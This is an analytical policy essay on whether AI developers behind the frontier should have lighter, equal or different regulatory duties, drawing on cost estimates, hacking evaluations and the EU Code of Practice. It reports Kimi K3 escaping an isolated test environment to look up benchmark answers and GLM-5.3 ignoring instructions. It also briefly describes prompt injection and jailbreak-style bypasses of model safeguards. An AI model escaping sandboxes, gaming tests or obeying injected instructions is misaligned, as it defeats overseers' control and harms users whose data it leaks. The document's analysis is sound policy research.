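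Running automated tests is cheap by comparison. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, takes about 1,000 runs per model. It cost its developers an estimated $50 to $500 per model, although the token counts and prices they list imply about $1,050 for the most expensive one. Running SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, once costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and thousands for some models according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

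*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) requires evaluators of dangerous capabilities to try to draw out the most a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it and giving it better tools. They also need proven expertise in the particular risk. Most of the money for a serious evaluation therefore goes on skilled people, whom a small developer would have to hire or borrow.

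None of these estimates separately covers the cost of protecting model weights or delaying a release, and either could cost more than all the evaluations. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites larger estimates for complying with the EU AI Act, of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system or as much as €400,000. But these are for AI systems, the products built on models, and are a poor guide to the cost of evaluating a frontier model. Advance estimates also tend to be too high. Finkel told the House small business committee that regulations have usually cost much less than economists predicted.

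At these prices the exemption test becomes harder to pass. A programme that cost $1.5 million and halved the chance of $10 billion in damage would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of that damage were at least 3 in 10,000. At $300,000, it would be worthwhile at 6 in 100,000. If the programme reduced the chance by only a tenth, both minimum chances would be five times higher. This matters because the cheapest duties, such as writing documents, may also do the least to prevent a catastrophe.

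The third premise, that fixed costs weigh more on small firms, has good support. In *Regulation and small business*, Douglas and Land Pejoska surveyed the research for the Australian Treasury and found that uniform requirements burden small firms more relative to their size. Lawfare gives the example of a $5,000 legal bill for updating a privacy policy, when a typical start-up spends about $55,000 a month. Such a company could not train a large model from scratch but could fine-tune one. The Future Society's figure of €824,000 would exceed its yearly spending.

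### Marginal risk and the EU's "similarly safe" rule

A trailing developer can make a stronger claim than that its model is less dangerous than the leader's. It can say that the model adds no danger at all, because anyone who wants to misuse AI already has a better tool. On this view, the regulator should measure marginal risk:

marginal risk = chance of a catastrophe if the developer releases the model − chance if it does not

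A dangerous model can still have a marginal risk close to zero. This argument for lighter duties is most convincing for the theft of weights, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than one that is free to download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, waives its robust security measures for a model if a more capable one is available for download. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, that waiver would cover most closed models below the frontier.

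The EU has written a narrower version into its Code of Practice, for developers whose models count as posing systemic risk. A company can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- Either it was on the market before the EU published the Code on 10 July 2025, or its developer completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator.
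- The company asking for relief knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has the weights and all the other information that a full assessment would need.
- There are no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then satisfy three more:

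- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible measurement error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

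The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin to allow for gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

In return, the company does not need independent outside evaluators before release. METR's template also drops the requirements for a full reassessment every six months and continuing access for outside evaluators. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the company also need not publish summaries of its framework and model report. The company still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks, because the comparison depends on both.

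The rule helps followers less than its name suggests, because it mainly benefits companies that have already done a full assessment and can use their own earlier models as the reference. A developer a few months behind Anthropic normally cannot use Claude, because it cannot see Claude's weights or inner workings. A newcomer without an earlier assessment would have to find a suitable open-weight model, perhaps one from before July 2025. If its model is no better than such open-weight models, it may also be able to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

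Uneven abilities are another obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is much closer to the leading models in software engineering than in scientific work. Such a model might qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons but, if it scored as well on the relevant cyber benchmarks as it does in software engineering, fail to qualify for cyberattacks.

### Missing safeguards and overlapping models

The first premise, that a less capable model poses less risk, holds only if other things are equal, and safeguards often differ. Suppose the leading model could help a novice make a pathogen, but its developer trains it to refuse and closes suspicious accounts. A somewhat weaker model without these protections may be more useful to the novice. The baseline for marginal risk should therefore be the help people can actually get from existing models, which may be much less than those models could give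 without safeguards. Some trailing models may also have dangerous abilities of their own.

The Code accounts for this by requiring a comparison of safeguards and by listing the ease of removing them and the method of release among the sources of systemic risk. A company that published the weights of a model as capable as its closed one would therefore struggle to argue that the two are similarly safe.

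Marginal risk also gives strange results when several companies have similar models. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and together they raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from almost nothing to 1 in 100. If any one of them withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four. Each company's marginal risk is about zero, so the test exempts all five, including the first to release such a model. Yet if all five adopted the $5 million programme and it halved the chance of a catastrophe, they would spend $25 million a year to prevent $50 million in expected damage.

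Now suppose that four of the companies adopt the programme and the fifth is exempt. Attackers move to the fifth, and most of the $20 million is wasted. A follower's marginal risk therefore rises as the leaders' safeguards improve, so an exemption that was harmless when no company had safeguards can undo the benefit once all the others have them.

Small additions to risk can also accumulate. When each company adds its own small, separate risk, the compliance costs add up as well, so this is no objection to the exemption test. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest one, the baseline moves. If each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, even though no developer has made a material addition. The EU rule should limit this drift, because a reference model released after July 2025 must itself have gone through the full assessment.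 The rule also requires that the reference model's risks be acceptable, whereas a pure marginal-risk rule would let a company excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another.

### Cutting the fixed cost

The fixed cost of compliance can fall, and each reduction weakens the case for exemption. If the cost of a $5 million programme fell to $1 million, the programme would be worthwhile at a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

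Shared testing tools are the most direct way to reduce the cost of safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Inspect to test AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems, changing only the tools the agents could use. Inspect also tracked costs and token use. A small developer that uses such a framework does not have to build its own, but it still needs people who can choose the tests and interpret the results.

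Cheaper testing can also be less reliable. *EarlyEval* describes a method for predicting early on whether an agent will complete a task, which saves computation while largely preserving the agents' scores and rankings. This is useful for comparing coding agents, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a rare late success may be the one that matters. The Code requires enough computing power for sufficiently long runs.

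*Automated Compliance* argues more broadly that AI systems will do more and more of the compliance work, including testing other models for weaknesses, running safety benchmarks and filing reports. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can largely automate compliance with it. Small firms would then avoid the period when compliance is most expensive. Some costs would remain, such as those of guarding a data centre, running tests that need human participants and observing any compulsory waiting period before a release.

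Governments can also lower the cost by coordinating their rules. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers, since a company that writes one report for several regulators pays the fixed cost only once. The EU's Code says only that the AI Office "may provide support or resources" to help small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, arrange outside evaluations.

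## The case for equal duties: dangerous capability below the frontier

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it.) Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describe these events in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

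Supporters of equal duties argue from cases like this one that a model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, regardless of its rank, and that developers behind the leaders gain each dangerous ability within months of them. They conclude that when a follower's model gains such an ability, the follower should take on the duties that were right for the leaders when their models gained it.

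Under equal duties, developers have the same duties when their models reach the same capability, even if they reach it at different times. Cohere would have the duties Anthropic should have had when Claude was no more capable than Command A+ is now, which are probably very light. Moonshot and Z.ai would have extensive duties. The argument also assumes that a capability is as dangerous when a follower gains it as it was when a leader did. This assumption is the argument's weakest point, because society has had some months to prepare by the time a follower catches up.

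### How many months behind

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of four months from daily comparisons. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score on the original index, the lag grows to six months.

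Other measurements cover narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on the institute's own hacking tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI has also estimated the lag between frontier models and the best models a person can run at home on a single gaming graphics card that costs less than $2,500.

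| Measurement | Models and abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on the day the weights came out | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, Ergo 175 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
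| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

The claim that followers arrive within months therefore holds for the strongest of them, but not for every company below the frontier. Mistral and Cohere are much further back. The lag also varies between releases. Raschka found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month.

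The gap shows no clear trend. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so its later, smaller figure shows followers catching up. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four.

The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest, partly because the leaders hold back some models. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software-engineering test.

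Followers also need much less compute than the leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of its estimate for the original GPT-4. Yet V3.2 scores 20 points higher on the index. A developer can therefore reach a level of capability that once took more than 10^25 operations while staying below the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk.

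### Hacking and biology

The clearest evidence of dangerous ability below the frontier comes from hacking tests. UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as the strongest models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success on it would not guarantee success against a well-defended company.

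Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. But extra attempts help only with tasks that a model can sometimes do, and V4-Pro did worse in the network than a second-tier Claude model from seven months earlier.

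Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable. Irregular, an AI security company, ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In a separate experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

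These models are less capable than the leaders. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. But the argument for equal duties only requires that followers pass some level at which a model becomes dangerous, and a model that can write working browser attacks for $1,000 may well have passed that level.

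The public evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how readily the model answers but not whether it can give accurate help.

Some indirect evidence comes from a decision by Anthropic. In May 2025 the company put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Nine weeks later Alibaba released the weights of an updated Qwen3-235B. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the Qwen model scores 145.8 and Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4, with overlapping margins of error. These scores give a regulator reason to ask for a test of the Qwen model's skill in biology, though they don't prove that the two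 models are similarly skilled there, particularly if open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Alibaba had no duty under American or European law to run such a test.

Some followers' models have also misbehaved without a human attacker. Kimi K3 broke out of an isolated test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An agent needs only enough skill to get past the barrier in front of it, though developers and regulators usually treat such behaviour as a problem for the most advanced models.

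### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot shows how fast a follower can close the gap, and how much it can do about that voluntarily. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

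Three months later Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the further-trained version of K3. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and a version of K3.1 Pro with the full training data solved 90.5%. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of the version it released, which solved 81%. These figures are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

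Removing attack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, probably because exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it, and Moonshot wanted to improve those skills. If so, removing attack material has a limited effect when a developer is also trying to make the model better at programming.

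Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count, its rival DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the cuts took Kimi from above that model to just below it. Moonshot could reasonably say that its release added little marginal risk. But the cuts changed Kimi's absolute capability much less, because a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a strong hacking tool.

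The method is harder to undo than refusal training. A user who downloads the weights can strip out refusals, but to restore knowledge that the model never acquired, they would have to train it on attack material, which takes more skill and money. Other developers could copy the approach, and a regulator could ask them to report the same two scores that Moonshot gave, one with the material and one without it.

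### Safeguards at the leaders and the followers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The tests suggest that followers have done less of this training than the leaders, or done it less well.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks they gave it to carry out as an agent. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI used to try to hijack it as an agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email, succeeded.

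With DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI met occasional refusals and got past them by asking again.

Z.ai tried to do better with GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra time did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but CAISI's tests of the previous GLM model point the same way.

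Leading developers' advantage lasts only while they control access. If someone stole the weights of a Claude model, the thief could remove its refusals and would avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

### Time to prepare

UK AISI calls the lag between leaders and followers preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders use that time well, an ability is less dangerous by the time a follower has it, and the follower could reasonably have lighter duties than the leader did.

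Under the cost-benefit test for exemptions, the amount of preparation needed to justify lighter duties depends on the yearly chance of harm. At 1 in 100, the $5 million programme in the earlier example saved $50 million a year. If preparation cut the possible damage by three-quarters, the programme would still save $12.5 million a year. Preparation would have to cut the damage by 90% before the programme only broke even. At 1 in 1,000, the programme only breaks even without preparation, so any preparation at all would favour lighter duties.

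A head start of a few months may not give defenders enough time. Anthropic's defenders found thousands of flaws during theirs, but finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that a fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was, and hospitals and small companies often install updates late. Preparing for biological attacks takes even longer, since vaccines and laboratory controls can take years. Although biology is the area with the weakest public evidence about followers' abilities, the case for equal duties may therefore be strongest there.

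Followers' models also help with defence. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. Both may be right about different victims, because an AI company can start using a new model for defence overnight, while most organisations need longer.

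### Cost

Compliance costs are a weaker objection here than for small developers in general, because the companies that reach dangerous capabilities are seldom tiny. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. The Future Society estimates that evaluating and documenting a very large model costs €1.41 million, or about 1.5% of that revenue. Developers behind the frontier have much smaller budgets than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, put together. But developers behind the frontier can reuse tests designed by the leaders and governments, and the British and American institutes have tested several of these developers' models at public expense.

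The larger burden falls on open-weight developers and goes beyond paperwork. The leaders' main protections depend on controlling access, so requiring the same protections from Moonshot would bar it from publishing its best models. Users would lose the ability to run those models privately, adapt them and keep them unchanged for as long as they like. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

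A regulator could avoid banning open-weight models by requiring the same result from every developer instead of the same methods. The rule would limit how much a model may help an attacker once any easily removed safeguards are gone. A closed developer could meet the limit with monitoring, but an open-weight developer would have to leave dangerous abilities out of the model. Moonshot's experience suggests that this is hard to do for hacking, so the rule might still amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Supporters of equal duties have to accept that or explain why openness justifies more risk.

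### Foreign developers and downloaded models

Governments can impose a duty more easily than they can enforce it. Many of the strongest developers below the frontier are Chinese, and American states have little power over a company with no office or assets there. Once a model's weights are public, penalizing the developer cannot remove the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked.

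If enforcement reaches only domestic companies, Amazon would bear duties on Ergo that Moonshot could ignore for Kimi, a more capable model. This would be unfair, and customers might switch to Kimi. The duties would then cost money without reducing the danger much.

That is a good argument against heavy duties on a domestic model that is weaker than a foreign one anyone can download, but it doesn't apply to a domestic developer whose model would be the most capable one available without safeguards. Governments also have some influence over foreign developers through the companies that sell access to their models. An American cloud company that hosts Kimi can monitor how the model is used and close accounts, whatever Moonshot does. Z.ai and Moonshot both took precautions without a foreign law to force them, so customers and public criticism may have some effect.

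American policy has not yet addressed this gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open models, even though nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

The consumer-hardware estimate implies a limit on what duties on developers can achieve. If a hobbyist can run last year's frontier model on a gaming computer, millions of people could fine-tune it for harm, and no regulator can evaluate them all. Duties can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes that widely available and change which abilities the original developers build in.

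### Duties that cost little

Some duties could apply to every developer, because they cost little whatever the company's size.

Incident reporting is the best example of a duty that could apply equally to all developers. The work it requires depends mostly on how many incidents occur, so a developer whose models cause none has to do little more than name a responsible person and learn the rules. Reporting may be more useful below the frontier, where fewer outsiders are watching. The duty would have to be limited to incidents the developer learns of, and regulators would need to set a high enough reporting threshold to avoid a flood of minor reports.

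California's SB 53 already bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Extending that rule to developers below the frontier would require no new tests or staff. A company could comply by saying nothing, though, so the rule would work better if developers also had to disclose whether they tested the model for help with hacking and biological weapons, how they tested it, and what they found. They could legally answer that they had not tested, which would still be useful for customers and regulators to know.

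A quick test for dangerous abilities is somewhat more expensive but still cheap for a company that trains its own model. At the advertised price, ten long runs of GLM-5.2 through the UK AISI network would cost about $460 in computing. Building such a test takes experts and money, but a public institute can build it once for everyone. Developers whose models score low would stop there, and the others would go on to a full evaluation. A quick test can miss abilities that a determined attacker would draw out, so the passing score would need a safety margin.

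For open-weight developers, timing matters as much as testing because releasing the weights is irreversible. The British and American institutes published their study of Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still holding back the weights, so outsiders can learn something useful about a model before its release. Moonshot and Z.ai both left about two weeks between announcing their latest models and the date set for releasing the weights. A duty to notify a public institute and give it access during that time would burden a developer with little more than a short delay, and the institute could warn defenders even if it had no power to stop the release.

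## The case for different duties: how enterprise models are sold and used

The arguments for lighter duties and for equal duties both ask how much of the leading laboratories' list a developer behind the frontier should take on. Some enterprise developers object to the list itself. A bank that installs a language model on its own servers worries less about biological weapons than about a leak of customer records or an unlawful loan decision. These developers argue that they need different duties because their models cause different harms, which the customer is usually the first to notice.

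### Harms inside an organisation

Companies connect enterprise models to data and systems that public chatbots rarely reach, such as contracts, medical notes and payroll systems. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider can hide instructions in a document or email the model will read to make it leak confidential text. The damage grows if the model can also send messages or change records without approval.

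Other harms can occur without anyone attacking the model. A model that writes code for a company's programmers may introduce a security flaw that criminals find months later. A model that summarises job applications may describe equally qualified people differently, or refuse more often when a CV is not in English. In a regulated industry, even an accurate model can cause problems. For example, a bank that must give reasons for refusing credit may break the law if it uses a model that ranks applicants well but cannot explain the ranking.

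These harms are far smaller than a catastrophe but far more frequent. Suppose 200 employers each use a model to summarise 5,000 applications a year, and it unfairly denies one applicant in 200 an interview. If those 5,000 people lose $500 each on average, the yearly harm is $2.5 million. By comparison, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 million. These figures are invented, but they show that a developer with a negligible chance of causing a catastrophe can still do enough harm to justify regulation.

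Customers already demand some protection. In May 2026, Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, a demanding security clearance for cloud services that American federal agencies use, according to Second Front (2026), which helped it through the process. A bank loses money when its data leaks, so it has good reason to write security into the contract. It has less reason to insist on fairness to job applicants, who have no say in that contract. The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger for discrimination than for data leaks.

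### Cohere's framework

The *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, which Cohere published in February 2025, gives the fullest statement of this position. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) set out three principles: it concentrates on risks that are already known, measured or observed; it judges them in the context of its own and its customers' uses; and it manages safety and security together throughout a model's development.

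The framework rates four harms as illustrations:

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summaries of CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Code for a company's own programmers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code to spread malware | Low | High to very high |

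Both low ratings depend on the customer. Cohere reasons that companies control what their staff may do with internal tools, and it accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere cleans and rebalances its training data and tests models for harmful output in the languages its customers use. Customers can choose a "Safety Mode", for example a strict one that blocks profanity and violence for a large workforce. Before a significant release, outside testers try to break into the model and the software container Cohere delivers it in.

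Monitoring depends on how the customer runs the model. Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it looks for malicious prompts and cuts off abusive accounts. In a private deployment it has no access to the customer's data or computers, so it commits to making sure customers understand that monitoring is their responsibility. This division makes sense in one respect, because an employer knows its staff and can tell an odd request from a routine one. But an employer will mainly look for harm to itself, and Cohere does not promise to check that customers monitor at all. A regulator could require developers to supply logging tools with every private deployment, and require customers to report serious incidents to the developer, which could then warn everyone else running the same model.

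Cohere accepts that long-term catastrophic risks deserve attention but leaves them out of its release decisions. It criticises research on biological weapons for considering only access to information, when an attack has many further steps, and for not systematically comparing models with other sources such as the internet. That objection still has some force for biology, where public evidence is thin. It no longer applies to hacking, because the British and American institutes now measure models' hacking ability directly. Under Cohere's own first principle, a measurable risk belongs in the assessment.

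### One duty compared

The table compares Cohere with Anthropic on the three parts of a risk framework. Anthropic's first entry is what it has urged Congress to require of every covered developer, and the other two describe its May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4.

| | Cohere | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Those observable today, such as discrimination, insecure code and data breaches | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions |
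| Finding that calls for action | The new model does significantly worse than the previous one in tests of safety or performance | The company can no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons |
| Action | Investigate and fix the problem before release | Apply stricter safeguards |

The second row matters most. Under what Cohere calls a "bright line" rule, a model is ready when tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. That works for qualities that should only improve, such as fairness or resistance to prompt injection, but not for abilities that become dangerous as they improve. If Cohere's next model were twice as good at exploiting software flaws, its coding scores would probably rise too, and the rule would give Cohere no reason to stop. Anthropic instead compared its model with a fixed level of ability.

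The leaders' list also has a gap, because the risks Anthropic proposes that the law cover include neither discrimination nor insecure code. A bank that bought a model from a developer that assessed only those risks would learn little about the problems it is most likely to face. An enterprise developer could keep Cohere's assessment and add one fixed limit on hacking ability. A quick test would usually show that its model is well below that limit.

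### Who answers for a modified model

Many customers adapt a model before they use it, or buy it from a firm that has done so. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model made by someone else, the "upstream developer". There are many downstream developers. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year.

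A modifier can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes by accident. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data made models less safe. They discuss three ways to deal with this:

- Governments can regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against the firm that created the risk, but it would have thousands of small firms to supervise, many of them with little knowledge of the base model.
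- Governments can make upstream developers limit the risk, for instance by restricting fine-tuning, screening customers or leaving a safety margin in their tests. This keeps the number of regulated firms small, but much of it is impractical for open-weight models, and it may lead developers to forbid useful changes.
- Governments can pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue. This costs least, but a victim may struggle to prove which firm caused the harm.

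Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and duties for upstream developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if harms from modified models accumulate.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The new provider's duties under the EU AI Act cover only its own changes. A firm that does not cross the threshold has none of the Act's duties for model providers.

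Almost no ordinary fine-tuning reaches that line. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a finished model, which found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A firm could therefore make a model substantially more capable while using perhaps a thirtieth of the compute that would make it a provider. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute. The guideline identifies firms that have nearly built a new model, which is a reasonable way to assign paperwork, but it misses most of the changes that affect safety.

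Williams and colleagues sketch an alternative based on what the modifier did. A firm would have duties if the original model was already regulated and the firm either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the upstream developer or a large gain in the model's capability in a dangerous field. The firm would then have to register and show that its version was still safe enough. If the law covered Kimi, these duties would apply to a firm that sold a version without refusals, but not to a call centre that taught Kimi its returns policy. The weakness is that modifiers have to judge their own cases, and the firms most likely to cause harm are the least likely to register.

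### How a weak rule on one firm can lower safety

Putting the safety duties on the customer, or on the firm that adapts the model for the customer, can go wrong even if the customer knows most about how it uses the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how.

Their simplest game has two firms. A maker builds a base model and brings its safety to a level a. An adapter then tailors the model to an industry and raises its safety to a final level s. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, so total revenue equals s. If the firms share it equally, their profits are

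maker: s/2 − a²

adapter: s/2 − (s − a)²

The adapter moves last, so we work out its choice first. Each extra unit of safety brings it half a unit of revenue, and each further unit costs more than the last. It does best by adding 0.25, however much the maker has added. The maker foresees this and, by the same calculation, also adds 0.25. The product has a total safety of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

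Now suppose a regulator requires only the adapter to deliver a safety of at least 0.49. If the maker adds nothing, the adapter has to reach 0.49 alone, which costs it 0.2401 and brings in 0.245. That leaves a tiny profit, so it complies. The maker then earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

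| Rule | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter must deliver 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Maker must reach 0.5, adapter must deliver 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop in this example is small, but a different required level can cause a larger one. With an equal split, a level below 0.375 changes nothing, because the maker would earn less by relying on it than by investing. Between 0.375 and 0.5, safety falls to the required level, so the worst rule lowers it by a quarter. A level somewhat above 0.5 raises safety at the adapter's expense. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the firms bargain over the split, safety again falls to 0.49, and the maker takes almost 88% of the revenue.

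The last row of the table shows why rules on both firms work better. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of what that work brings in, so without a rule both do too little. Neither can rely on the other's promise to do more, but a rule that binds both provides that assurance, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

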